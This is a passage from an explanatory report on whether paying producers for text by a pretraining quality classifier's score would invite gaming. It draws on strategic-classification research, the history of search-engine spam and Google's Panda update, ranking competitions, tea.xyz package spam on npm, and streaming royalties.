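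Something similar has already happened to job applications. In April 2023, the freelance marketplace Freelancer.com gave some of its members a tool that wrote a cover letter for any job with one click. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied more than five million applications from before and after the launch. They measured how closely each letter matched the wording of the job post. Before the launch, this measure helped to predict whether the employer would reply. Using the tool raised it by 1.31 standard deviations, and raised it most for people whose letters had been least tailored.

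The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply then fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell the two kinds apart. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores instead, and the correlation between those scores and replies rose by 22%. Over the few months they studied, Cui and colleagues found no change in the number of jobs filled or completed. That was partly because employers had a record of workers' past work, whereas a developer looking at a page from an unknown website may have nothing comparable.

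### When payment would produce better text

A writer can raise a score by improving the page as well as by gaming the classifier, but the 50-cent example covers only gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when a scoring rule can reward real effort. In their example, a teacher sees only a student's test and homework scores. The student can cheat on the test, copy the homework, or study, which raises both scores.

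A version for text might use one score for clear explanation and another for accuracy, measured by how well a page's claims agree with other sources. Suppose an hour spent testing a puncture repair and writing it up raises each score by 2 points. An hour of adding explanatory phrases raises only the clarity score, by 3 points, and an hour of inventing plausible references raises only the accuracy score, also by 3. If the developer pays for only one of the scores, a writer earns more by padding or inventing references, whichever raises that score, than by testing the repair. If the developer pays for the sum, testing the repair earns more, because it adds 4 points an hour and each of the tricks adds 3.

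Honest work can win as long as

2/3 + 2/3 ≥ 1

where each fraction is what an hour of honest work adds to a score, divided by what an hour of the best trick adds. If the tricks improve to 5 points an hour, the total drops to 2/5 + 2/5 = 0.8. A producer can then fake the results of an hour's honest work in 48 minutes, and has 12 minutes left to push the scores higher still. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that in this situation no formula that rewards higher scores will get people to do only the honest work. They also proved that whenever some such formula would succeed, a simple weighted sum would too.

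Whether gaming pays more than honest work therefore depends on how a developer combines the classifiers. Applied to the two scores here, Nemotron-CC's rule of taking the highest gives 2 points for an hour of honest work and 3 for an hour of either trick, so it would reward gaming, whereas adding the scores would reward the work. Language models could shift the balance in either direction, because they make it easier to add phrases but can also help a careful writer find mistakes.

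When gaming is the most efficient way to raise a score, a higher threshold can still sort people correctly, but it gives up the chance to encourage real improvement (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022, *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve*). The page at 2.9 may have lacked one clear step, and its author no longer has any reason to add it. When real improvement is the most efficient way, according to the same paper, the developer should publish the plain rule and let people improve.

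In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), gaming takes little effort but its result is uncertain, while improvement takes more effort and its result is certain. People just below the threshold game, since they need only a little luck. People further away improve their work if the effort is low enough. Moving the threshold changes who falls into each group, but it can't turn a population that games into one that improves, because that depends on how gaming and improvement compare in effort and effectiveness.

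### What honest writers pay

The page at 3.1 was already good enough. Its author spent nothing to get it accepted under the old threshold and now has to spend 30 cents. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden as the average of such costs over everyone who deserves to pass. It proves that, for a broad class of cost functions, any classifier that is more accurate under gaming than the ordinary one also imposes a higher social burden.

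In the 50-cent example, suppose good pages' scores are spread evenly between 3 and 5. If raising a score costs $2 a point and the threshold is 3.25, writers of good pages spend about 3 cents a page on average, since most of their pages pass unchanged. If it costs $0.20 a point and the threshold is 5, they spend an average of 20 cents a page, or 40% of the payment. Honest writers can therefore lose more when gaming is cheap, because the developer has to set the threshold much higher.

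The burden also falls unevenly. Milli and colleagues give the example of an employer who treats grammatical errors as a sign of carelessness, although a careful applicant may make them because English is a second language. A good page about punctures by such a writer might score 2.9 instead of 3.1. Raising the score to a threshold of 3 would cost the writer 20 cents, but raising it to 3.25 would cost 70 cents, so at the higher threshold the page disappears from the corpus. So does a page that scores 3.1 if its writer has to spend $4 to gain a point.

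In a sample of 301,536 credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. A lender that raised its threshold to guard against gaming would widen the gap in what the two groups had to do to get a loan. Rewriting tools might narrow the equivalent gap between writers, since the people who wrote the weakest letters on Freelancer.com gained most from using one.

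Many good writers wouldn't take part in a payment scheme. A blogger who has never heard of the classifier won't alter a page that scores 3.1, so a threshold of 3.25 would remove it. The developer could avoid this by keeping a lower threshold for unpaid text.

### Retraining on altered text

Developers could respond to gaming by collecting the altered pages and training a new classifier on them. Producers would then respond to the new classifier, and so on. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, studied this kind of loop, in which predictions change the thing they predict. If *θ*ₜ stands for the classifier's settings in round *t*, and *D*(*θ*ₜ) for the data that people produce in response, then each round of retraining chooses

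*θ*ₜ₊₁ = the *θ* with the smallest average error on *D*(*θ*ₜ)

Repeated retraining settles down if people's behaviour doesn't change too sharply when the classifier changes a little. Let *ε* measure how strongly the data respond to the classifier, *β* how strongly the data affect training, and *γ* how sharply the training error rises away from its minimum. Retraining is guaranteed to converge if *εβ*/*γ* is less than 1, and each round multiplies the distance to the resting point by at most that ratio. With a ratio of one half, at most about 3% of the distance is left after five rounds. If the ratio is 1 or more, convergence is no longer guaranteed. Cheap rewriting probably increases *ε*, because a small change in the classifier could lead producers to rewrite millions of pages.

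A classifier can reach a resting point, where the developer has no reason to change it given the text that people now write, even though a different classifier might have led them to write something better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, compare this to an echo chamber. They add that a predictor can reduce its errors either by learning about people or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. A developer that pays by score would steer writers towards text that its classifier already recognises.

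Retraining may never settle if only some producers respond to the classifier. Suppose the threshold is 3.25 and the producers who respond have raised their pages' scores to it. The only pages left between 3 and 3.25 belong to people who ignore the classifier, and those pages are good. A newly trained classifier will lower the threshold to let them in. Producers who respond will then raise pages from below 3 to the new threshold, and the next classifier will have to raise the threshold again. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) proves, for a simple case with a single score, that the threshold keeps moving back and forth like this whenever any share of the population, however small, ignores the classifier and the rest respond perfectly.

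These results assume that the developer eventually learns the true labels, as a bank does when a borrower fails to repay. In pretraining, nobody directly observes whether a single page was useful, so the labels have to come from somewhere else, usually a language model.

Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, studied an extreme version in which a classifier labels most of its own new training data. People change their features to get accepted, the classifier labels them as good, and the next classifier learns that more people are good. The acceptance rate rises every round. With five human-labelled examples for every hundred labelled by the classifier, it approached 100% on many of the datasets they tried. The share of people who are really qualified can fall from one round to the next. It never drops below its starting level, but only because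 their theoretical model assumes that every change is a real improvement. The classifiers behind FineWeb-Edu and Beam were trained on a separate language model's labels, so they wouldn't create quite the same loop. They could still drift if the labelling model also overrated the altered pages.

### Keeping the classifier secret

One response to gaming is to keep the classifier secret. The leading companies already do this, but it is too late for FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which is public. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy lasts, because information leaks and outsiders can learn a rule by watching its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions a German project that collected people's credit records to reverse-engineer a secret credit score. Paying for each page would make reverse-engineering easier, because every payment reveals one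 of the classifier's decisions. A single monthly sum, like the one in Google's pilot, reveals much less.

Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the classifier's error when people have to guess the rule, minus its error when they know it. This price can be high even when the guess is only slightly wrong. Suppose the developer has raised the threshold to 3.25 and kept it secret, and producers believe it is 3.2. The owners of good pages between 3 and 3.2 pay to raise them to exactly 3.2, and all of those pages fail. The owners of good pages between 3.2 and 3.25 think their pages already pass, and those fail too. An error of 0.05 in the producers' guess therefore leads the classifier to reject every good page between 3 and 3.25, a range five times as wide as the error.

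Secrecy can also help. If the developer had left the threshold at 3 and producers believed it was 2.9, those gaming the classifier would stop just short of 3 and every page would get the right result. But the threshold of 3.25 works only if honest producers know how far to move, so a developer that plans for gaming and also hides the rule can end up worse off than one that does either alone. In experiments on loan data, secrecy disproportionately harmed applicants with few social connections, who had fewer examples to learn from.

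Any benefit from keeping a classifier secret tends to fade. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) describes simulated applicants who update their beliefs after each decision they see. If those decisions are enough to identify the classifier, its accuracy should approach what it would have been if published. Frequent changes to the classifier don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), people respond to a weighted average of past classifiers because they can't see the current one. Hiding the current classifier can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* (unrelated to the one above) sets the weighting. This is a factor of ten when *γ* is 0.9.

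### How people actually respond

Real people adjust less precisely than the producers in the model. If everyone moved exactly as far as they needed to, scores would pile up at the threshold and leave a gap just below it. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that American credit scores don't bunch at 620, a common cutoff for the best loans, and that Yelp restaurant ratings don't bunch where the site rounds up to the next half star. They also describe a field experiment in Kenya that paid people if an app classified them as having a high income. Those who could see the app's formula tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, though by very different amounts, while those who couldn't see it often changed in the wrong direction.

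School exams in New York were an exception. Before a reform in 2012, the number of scores jumped at the pass mark because teachers nudged students over it while grading. The teachers knew the exact rule and had complete control over the score. A publisher with a downloaded classifier and a rewriting model would have much the same control, since it could check each draft and stop as soon as the page passed. Large publishers also have decades of practice with Google's search rankings, so they are likely to behave more like the teachers than like the app's users in Kenya.

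If producers turn out to respond imperfectly, a threshold of 3.25 is stricter than necessary. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that, among a wide range of plausible assumptions about how people respond, perfect rationality leads to the highest threshold and therefore the heaviest burden on honest people. A little randomness in people's responses can also allow retraining to settle.

### New pages instead of altered ones

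The most doubtful assumption for text is that each producer has one page and can only alter it. Unlike a school applicant, who can apply only as one person, a publisher can add a thousand pages. If a language model can generate a page that passes for one cent, each page makes a profit of 49 cents, and a million pages make $490,000. Raising the threshold by the payment divided by the cost of a point helps little, because that remedy relies on bad pages starting with low scores. A new page has no earlier score, so its producer can aim for 3.25 from the start.

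The developer could limit its losses by splitting a fixed budget, say $500,000, equally among all accepted pages. Producers would then keep adding pages until each one earned only what it cost to make. If a page costs a cent to make, they would stop at 50 million pages. Someone who spent an hour testing ways to find a slow leak would also earn a cent for a page about it.

A percentile threshold protects the budget, but it can still let generated pages displace good ones. If a developer keeps the top tenth of 1,000 pages, 100 pass. If someone adds 500 generated pages that all score higher than the originals, the developer keeps 150 pages, all of them generated. Deduplication would catch some of these, but it would usually miss thoroughly rephrased copies.

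Good writers are especially vulnerable if their work costs more to produce. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that more able programmers on Freelancer.com tended to have somewhat higher costs. Before language models spread, a cover letter one standard deviation more tailored helped a worker as much as cutting the bid by $26. In a simulation of the same market without informative letters, workers competed mainly on price, and employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers ended up slightly better off because they paid lower wages. An AI developer might not benefit, since it would have to train on whatever the cheapest producers supplied.

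There are signs that people submit more text, as well as more polished text, when writing takes less effort. Cui and colleagues cite a 2025 report from LinkedIn that job applications had risen by 45% in a year, an increase that many people attribute largely to AI. Their own data can't show how far applications might rise, because Freelancer.com limits free members to six a month and members on the $8.95 plan to 100. A scheme that paid for every accepted page would need its own limit on submissions, or a way to make bad pages expensive, such as audits and penalties.

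## What happened when search rankings became worth money?

Search companies have dealt with a version of this problem since the 1990s. Google doesn't pay publishers for ranking well, but a page near the top of its results gets visitors, who bring in money from adverts and sales. Publishers have responded much as the theory of gaming predicts. Several times, a search company found a measure that picked out good pages, publishers learned to raise their scores without improving their pages, and the company had to repair the measure.

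### Links as votes

Early search engines relied heavily on the words in a page, so page owners added words to rank higher. Some hid popular search terms in white text on a white background, a trick Matt Cutts mentions in WNYC Studios' *Matt Cutts, Head of Google's Web Spam Team*.

PageRank, the method that made Google's name, used links instead. People usually link to pages they find useful, so a link works like a vote, and a vote from an important page counts for more. The score of page *i* is

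*p*(*i*) = *c* × (sum of *p*(*j*)/out(*j*) over every page *j* that links to *i*) + (1 − *c*)/*N*

where out(*j*) is the number of links on page *j*, *N* is the number of pages on the web, and *c* is a constant, usually 0.85. Each page divides most of its score among the pages it links to. The last term gives every page a small score of its own, even if nobody links to it.

That small score made PageRank easy to exploit, because anyone can create more pages. A link farm is a group of pages that exist only to raise the score of one target page. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, proved that a farm works best when all its other pages link only to the target and the target links back to them. With *k* of these helper pages and no links from outside, the target's score is

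(*ck* + 1) / ((1 + *c*)*N*)

Suppose a shop that sells puncture kits creates 100 blank pages that link to its home page, and the home page links back to them. The home page's score rises from 0.15/*N* to about 46/*N*, roughly 310 times as high, although its text hasn't changed. If another shop has done the same, the two can link their home pages to each other instead of to the blank pages. Each home page then scores 86/*N*. The total score of the two shops' pages stays the same, but less of it goes to the blank pages.

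*Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) had already proposed a fix. Human experts check a small set of sites, and only the sites they approve start with a score. That score spreads through links, weakening at each step. Under this system, the shop's blank pages have no score to pass on. The researchers tested it on 31 million sites crawled by AltaVista, an early search engine, and found that fewer than 200 approved sites were enough to filter spam out of a significant part of the web.

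TrustRank relies on good pages rarely linking to bad ones, so it gives spammers a reason to get links from good pages. They can post links on unmoderated message boards or build what Gyöngyi and colleagues call a honey pot, a set of useful pages, such as copies of technical manuals, that attracts honest links and contains hidden links to spam. Some businesses bought links. Weintraub (2011), in *Google cuts its content farm subsidy*, reports that Google penalised the retailer J.C. Penney after its SEO firm had apparently bought links, and then penalised Overstock over links that students had put on their schools' websites.

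Google now seems to use something like TrustRank. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), an exhibit from the antitrust case against Google, Kim describes PageRank as a measure of distance from a known good source. PageRank is now one input to a broader quality score.

### Articles written to match searches

Content farms were harder to deal with than link farms because they published readable articles, whereas link farms could consist of pages that nobody would want to read. The best-known content farm was Demand Media, which started in 2006 and owned the how-to site eHow. According to the company's stock market filing, quoted in Search Engine Land's *Demand Media's IPO*, its software found topics using data on what people searched for, then estimated whether advertisers would value an article and whether the company could produce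 it cheaply enough.

Demand Media paid freelancers about $15 to $20 a story, according to Mangalindan (2011), in *Analysts like Demand Media. Its writers?* In the second quarter of 2010, it produced an average of more than 5,700 articles and videos a day, according to its IPO filing, as cited in CBS News' *Demand Media IPO Filing Shines Harsh Light on Its Strategy*. It could afford this partly because a how-to article keeps attracting readers. Fortune's *Lack of demand for Demand Media* (2010) reported that the company spread the cost of its content over five years.

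About 40% of the page views on Demand's own sites came directly from search engines, and 26% of its revenue in the first half of 2010 came from advertising arrangements with Google. Google was both sending readers to Demand and paying it for the adverts they saw. This came close to paying Demand by its search ranking, though not by a quality score.

People phrase their searches differently, which gave Demand a reason to publish several articles on the same subject. Search Engine Land found eHow promoting two articles called "How to Apply for a Credit Card Online" and a third called "How to Apply Online for Credit Cards", though a reader needed only one. Kim recalled that some other farms paid even less, giving students 50 cents an article, and published thousands of articles on each topic.

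Content farms also published things that people wanted. Danny Sullivan, who wrote the Search Engine Land article, thought that plenty of Demand's content was helpful and plenty was substandard. Amit Singhal, who ran Google's ranking algorithm, had told the Financial Times that filling an information gap was good for the world. Someone with a flat tyre might be happy with an article on patching a tube that was written for $15. Such articles became a problem when thousands of them crowded out a guide by someone who had tested the repair.

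### Panda

Google's 2011 Panda update is the closest precedent for a pretraining quality classifier, because it used software to extend judgements about a sample of pages to a large part of the web. Singhal and Cutts explained its origins to Steven Levy of Wired in an interview that McGee's *Google Speaks More About The Farmer Update, AKA Panda Update* covered at the time. A new indexing system had let Google add pages much faster, including many poor ones. The spam team could already deal with random gibberish, but these pages contained shallow text that read more like normal prose.

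Google sent sites to outside testers and asked them questions about trust, such as whether they would give a site their credit card details. Engineers used the answers to define low quality, then built a classifier to separate the kinds of site that testers trusted from the kinds they didn't. FineWeb-Edu's developers followed nearly the same steps in 2024, but they asked Llama for the judgements and asked about educational value instead of trust.

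Google launched its Panda update in the United States in February 2011. According to Google's announcement, *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011), the update noticeably changed the results for 11.8% of queries. It lowered the ranking of sites that copied others or added little, and raised sites with original reporting, research or analysis.

Google could also check the classifier against the choices of people who had not helped build it. A week earlier, it had released a browser extension that let users block sites from their search results. Panda affected 84% of the several dozen domains that users blocked most. This check was more independent than the published one for FineWeb-Edu's classifier, but it didn't show how many good sites Panda had demoted.

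In April, Google extended Panda to English-language searches worldwide and began using data on which sites users had blocked as an input in some cases. The new signals affected about 2% of US queries (Singhal, 2011). This probably improved the results, but it made the blocking data less useful as an independent check. It also gave publishers a reason to get people to block their competitors.

The first version of Panda mostly affected large sites. Search Engine Land's *Panda 2.0* attributes this to large sites having more pages, traffic and links for Google to assess. The April version reached smaller sites. Google's *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011) reports that Panda typically affected 6 to 9% of queries when it launched in other languages that August.

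### What Google told publishers

Google kept Panda's signals secret to prevent gaming, but its *More guidance on building high-quality sites* (2011) lists 23 questions that Google's engineers asked themselves when designing such algorithms. They include whether an expert or enthusiast wrote the article, whether the site has several overlapping articles on one topic, whether the page adds much to what other results offer, and whether readers would expect to see it in a printed magazine.

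Google told publishers what qualities it wanted in a page but not how its software measured them. Honest publishers could use the questions to improve their pages, while dishonest ones had to guess which features the software treated as signs of expertise. Publishing the questions avoided some of the harm that secrecy does in the theoretical models, but a publisher whose ranking fell still couldn't find out which question it had failed. Google also refused to make manual exceptions for sites that thought Panda had misjudged them.

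Google's guidance on Panda also warned that poor pages in one part of a site could lower the ranking of the rest. If a payment scheme scores every page separately, a publisher can add a thousand weak pages and lose nothing when most of them fail, but under Panda those pages could reduce traffic to the site's good ones. The penalty mattered less to spammers, who could abandon a site and start another. Google suggested moving weak pages to a different domain as one way for a site to recover.

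### What happened to Demand Media

Demand reported that search referrals fell by 20% after Panda and that eHow's page views fell by 12%. Sistrix, a search consultancy, estimated that eHow's visibility in Google had dropped by 66%, but Adweek's *Demand Media* reports that the company rejected that figure. The longer decline is clearer, with eHow's unique US visitors falling from 70.5 million in March 2011 to 46.3 million in September 2013, according to Benton Institute's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons*. Later Google updates and the growth of social media may have contributed.

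Demand then changed what it produced. It had once offered freelancers tens of thousands of assignments a day, but some of them told Mangalindan that by November 2011 the number had dropped to about 500, and sometimes to 150. Digiday's *Demand Media tries to remake its content farm image* reports that the company eventually deleted 2.4 million eHow articles, two thirds of its articles on everyday tasks. It deleted instructions for opening a refrigerator door but kept "How to boil an egg" because people still found it useful.

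This is good evidence that a better classifier can change what publishers write as well as how they rank. But it took a long time. Kim said in 2025 that he had started Google's page quality team 17 years earlier, around when content farms became a problem, so Google took about three years to launch Panda after recognising the problem.

### Helpful content and mass-produced pages

In August 2022, Google introduced its helpful-content system, which lowered the ranking of sites that had a lot of material written mainly to attract search traffic. In March 2024, it merged this system into its main ranking software and adopted a policy against "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings. The policy applies whether people or machines write the pages.

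Google had expected these changes to reduce low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 40%, and it later put the reduction at 45%. It didn't publish the measurements behind either figure. Low-quality pages seem to have remained a problem, since Kim said in February 2025 that people still complained about them and that AI was making the problem worse.

### A year of product reviews

Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, provide independent evidence on how long the repairs last. They listed 7,392 searches for product reviews, from "best headphones" to "best anvils", and repeatedly collected the top 20 results for each from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. They first collected results in August 2022, then about every two weeks from late October until September 2023, for a total of 6.6 million results.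 Google made eleven substantial updates in that time, including three to its helpful-content system and three to its ranking of product reviews.

The researchers focused particularly on affiliate links, which earn a page's owner a commission when a reader buys something. These links appeared on 29% of the pages from Google, 42% of those from Bing and 41% of those from DuckDuckGo, compared with 2.35% of pages in a general collection of popular web pages. Some of that difference is natural, because searches for reviews return reviews, which often contain affiliate links.

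A fairer comparison is with ChatNoir, a research search engine that ranks pages with a simple word-matching formula and that publishers have no reason to target. For the same searches, 18% of its results contained affiliate links. The commercial engines plausibly returned more because publishers were gaming their rankings. Another plausible reason is that ChatNoir was worse at finding reviews, which made up 39% of its results and 54% of Google's by the researchers' rough classification.

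Pages nearer the top of the commercial results tended to have more affiliate links, longer text and more repetitive wording. Across the 20 positions, the correlation between position and the average number of affiliate links was −0.99, where a negative value means more links nearer the top. Averaging over so many pages hides most of the variation between them, so this figure overstates how closely links and position were related for individual pages. The researchers could not predict a page's position from these features.

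Google's updates reduced spam, but often only temporarily. Spam sites tended to disappear within two weeks of an update, and some later came back. The number of affiliate links in Google's results fell sharply after the updates of August and September 2022, rose slowly, and fell again after updates in February and April. By the end of the study, Google's results seemed to contain less affiliate spam than at the start. Bing started out worse but improved more. Meanwhile, the vocabulary of the pages on all three engines became steadily more repetitive.

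Some publishers exploited a site's reputation instead of manipulating its text. Several spam sites had begun as apparently legitimate review sites, then suddenly switched to publishing masses of scraped Amazon listings. Others had probably changed hands or been hijacked. Respected magazines also added separate sections of weak reviews, and magazines were the most common kind of site to enter Google's top 30 for the first time. Google's 2024 rules also covered outsiders publishing pages on a respected site to take advantage of its ranking. A pretraining filter that trusted sites because of their past pages would be open to the same tricks.

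The study covers only product reviews, which the researchers chose because commercial pressure on them is especially strong. Other searches, such as how to fix a puncture, might return much better pages. The study has no data from before 2022, so it can't show whether Google is worse than it was ten years earlier. It also ended before Google's November 2023 reviews update, as Search Engine Land's *New research study asks if Google Search is getting worse* points out.

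The study's measures of quality are also indirect, and nobody checked whether the reviews gave good advice. Affiliate links don't show that a review is bad, since an honest reviewer who has tested every product may use them too. The main measure of repetition divides the number of different words on a page by the total number of words, and that ratio normally falls as a text gets longer. Highly ranked pages were longer, so they would look somewhat more repetitive even if they were just as well written.

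### Ranking competitions

Experiments can isolate the effect of ranking incentives better than observations of the web, where other things change at the same time. In a line of research that Oren Kurland and Moshe Tennenholtz call competitive search, authors compete to get their documents ranked highly for a particular query. *CSP* (2025), which describes a simulator for these contests, sets out the usual procedure. Each author starts with a document supplied by the organisers. In every round, the authors revise their documents, then see the new ranking and read their rivals' documents before the next round.

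Goren and Tennenholtz (2020), in *Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification*, entered a bot in ranking competitions against human authors. The bot could see only the rankings, not the formula that produced them. In each revision, it replaced one passage of its document with another, and it had learned to choose passages that would improve the ranking while maintaining the quality of the text. It compared favourably with the human authors on ranking, quality and relevance.

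So a document can climb a ranking without getting worse, even when a bot edits it. But this bot maintained quality because its designers had made that one of its goals. A publisher who earned money only from the score would have no reason to maintain quality. The experiment also suggests that keeping a ranking formula secret gives limited protection, since the bot succeeded using only the observed rankings.

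*Competitive Retrieval* (2024) had authors write for several queries about the same topic at once. They borrowed content from documents that had ranked highly in earlier rounds, though somewhat less when they used AI tools. Borrowing on a large scale could make a corpus more uniform even if each document remained good. The paper also proves that, with several queries, the competition may have no equilibrium, a point at which every author is content to stop revising. Earlier work found that competitions over a single query do have one. A pretraining classifier gives each page one score, so in that respect it resembles the single-query case.

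These competitions leave out most of what made content farms a problem. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) explains that research in this area focuses on changes that don't reduce a document's quality, and sets aside spam. Competitors also revise existing documents, whereas Demand could publish thousands of new ones every day.

### Did search stay useful?

The history of search could be read as a success, and as evidence that gaming a measure doesn't always make it useless. Bevendorff and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 80% of web pages use some form of SEO, yet people still rely on search engines every day.

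Some SEO also makes pages better. Google's *Another step to reward high-quality sites* (2012) gives the example of replacing industry jargon with words that ordinary people search for. A bicycle shop that changes "inner tube failure" to "flat tyre" helps both the search engine and the customer. Google has also used its rankings to get improvements it wanted. When more people began browsing on phones, it told website developers that pages designed for phones would rank highly in searches from phones. Pandu Nayak, another Google engineer, recalls this in the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025). The incentive matched Google's goal because the easiest way to make a page look as if it worked on a phone was to make it work on one.

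The evidence on expertise is less encouraging. Bevendorff and colleagues describe a user study of medical websites in which people judged the more heavily optimised pages to show less expertise. Expertise is much harder for software to measure than page layout, and it is closer to what a pretraining classifier is meant to detect.

Search has survived only because search companies kept working on it. Google's Panda update was one of roughly 500 improvements the company expected to make to search in 2011. A developer who paid for text by its score would also need to keep repairing the classifier, but would have less to work with.

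### How pretraining differs

Google can measure what readers do. One of its signals, Navboost, uses 13 months of data on which results people click for each query. Google also records how long people stay on a page before returning to the results. If most visitors leave a puncture guide after five seconds, it probably didn't help them, even if a classifier would rate its text highly. Nayak said that people can easily manipulate clicks, and that one early measure was biased because higher-ranked results get more clicks. Still, clicks come from readers, and a pretraining filter has no equivalent data.

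Google also combines more than 100 basic signals, and drops some when changes to the web make them less reliable. Its page quality score most resembles a pretraining score, because it mostly stays the same whatever the user searches for. Kim thought this made it easy for competitors to reverse-engineer the score from Google's data, though he had some motive to emphasise this because Google was resisting demands to share that data. Publishers who want to raise a search ranking have to deal with relevance and clicks as well as quality. To get through a pretraining filter, they would need to pass some mechanical rules and then satisfy one or a few fixed scores.

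Mistakes are also easier to correct in search. When Google demotes a bad page, the next person to search gets a better result. When a developer discovers that a filter let in bad text, the model may already have learned from it, as with the adverts in Nemotron 3 Nano's translated data. Cleaning the dataset helps the next model, but completely removing the text's influence on the current one means retraining it, which is extremely expensive for a large model.

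Search also limits mass production because only a few pages can appear near the top for any query. The thousandth article on patching a tube therefore usually earns almost nothing. Paying for every accepted page would not limit production in this way.

Developers have some advantages over Google too. One bad page at the top of the search results can mislead everyone who reads it, whereas one bad page among billions usually has little effect on a model. Google also has to rank pages that appeared the same morning and answer within a second, while a developer can hold new text for months, compare it with the rest of the corpus and train small test models on it before deciding whether to use it or pay for it.

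## How have people responded to other automatic scorers?

Content farms took years to become a serious problem for Google, but a payment scheme that relies on an automatic score can now fill with junk in weeks, because the people gaming it can use automation too.

### Tokens for software packages

The clearest example is tea.xyz, a project that set out to pay free software developers. Most programs rely on packages, which are ready-made pieces of code published by others, and each package lists the other packages it needs. Many developers of widely used packages earn nothing from them. Howell, Borrel and colleagues set out the project's design in *A Decentralized Protocol for Open-Source Developers to Capture the Value They Create*. They proposed paying these developers in a cryptocurrency called TEA, according to a score called teaRank.

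The exact formula for teaRank is secret, but the score builds on PageRank, with dependencies in place of links. A package scores highly if many other packages depend on it, directly or indirectly. Authors who register a package receive tokens if its teaRank is above a threshold. According to *Spilling the Tea* (Wyss, De Carli and Davidson, 2025), tea distributes the tokens daily in proportion to teaRank, which uses a logarithmic scale.

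A logarithmic scale prevents a few famous packages from receiving nearly all the rewards, but it also favors anyone who registers many packages. If the score were the base-10 logarithm of the number of dependents, one package with 10,000 dependents would score 4, while a hundred packages with 100 dependents each would score 2 apiece, or 200 in total. The same 100 dependents could count for all hundred packages, because a package can list any number of dependencies.

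Howell and colleagues knew people would try to cheat. They decided against paying by downloads because people could buy fake installations. They also found that PageRank's defences against spam worked less well for software, where authors write most of the information about a package themselves. They planned to have experienced programmers, called "tea tasters", review packages and stake tokens on their verdicts. Reviewers who vouched for bad work, and authors who ignored reported faults, would lose part of their stake.

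Spam arrived while tea was still running a test network, which opened in early 2024. The tokens on it had no value, but participants collected points that they might later exchange for something. *Digital Detritus*, an account by the software security company Phylum, describes the spam on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. People normally publish 500 to 1,000 new packages there each day, but by early March the daily number had peaked at more than seven times the usual level. Spammers were cloning a handful of existing packages, giving the copies random names and making them depend on one another. One copy, "far-web3-neck", had 7,721 other packages depending on it. Phylum's researchers also joined the project's chat server, where they found participants who knew nothing about software development.

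A year later, Wyss and colleagues examined all 3.9 million packages on npm. They found 50,953 registered with tea and judged 98.6% of those to be likely spam. They counted 207,101 likely spam packages in total, including those published only to depend on other packages. Their filter flagged a package if it dated from 2024 or later, had no more than 350 downloads a week (roughly what bots alone can produce), and either was registered with tea or depended on other flagged packages. An honest beginner's first registered package could meet these conditions, so 98.6% may be somewhat too high. But only 2.7% of the flagged packages had a file structure that no other flagged package shared, compared with 74% of the packages that seemed legitimate, which suggests that most of the flagged packages came from templates.

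Most of the spam packages probably appeared in the first few months, with further waves later. News reports often describe tenfold growth, from 15,000 packages in April 2024 to more than 150,000 in November 2025. AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* gives both numbers and calls the growth exponential, but they come from different companies using different methods. Wyss and colleagues had already counted more than 150,000 packages eight months before the November 2025 count, and Phylum's 2024 count was also well above 15,000 once it included dependents.

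According to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Detects 150,000 NPM Packages in Worm-Powered Campaign*, each package in the 2025 wave contained a routine that generated and published more packages in an endless loop. Many also depended on each other in circles, much as the pages of a link farm link back to their target.

Security researchers outside the scheme slowed the spam. AWS sent its findings to the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, which gave each package an identifier, usually within 30 minutes, so that other companies could block it. Tea itself limited how much score a package could pass to its dependencies and watched for sudden changes in the number of dependents. Wyss and colleagues point out that a spammer could avoid triggering the check for sudden changes by publishing slowly enough to look natural. According to a later Blockworks description of the project, teaRank was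 still calculated from dependency data.

Even if tea paid no spammers, npm had to store their packages, and 93.8% of those that Wyss and colleagues flagged were still on npm in March 2025. Paying for text could have the same side effect. A developer might refuse to pay for a million generated pages about punctures, but their owner would have little reason to delete them, and every other developer crawling the web would have to deal with them.

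### Royalties for plays

Music streaming services pay much larger sums, and they have been dealing with cheats for longer. The score is the number of plays. The Next Web (2026) explains that services divide royalties from a single pot, so in simplified form

payment = pot × (this artist's plays / all plays)

If a streaming service divides $1,000 among artists by number of plays, and listeners play 1,000 songs, each play earns $1. If someone adds 100 fake plays, they collect about $91, all of it from the other artists. The service pays out $1,000 either way, so it has less reason to look for fraud.

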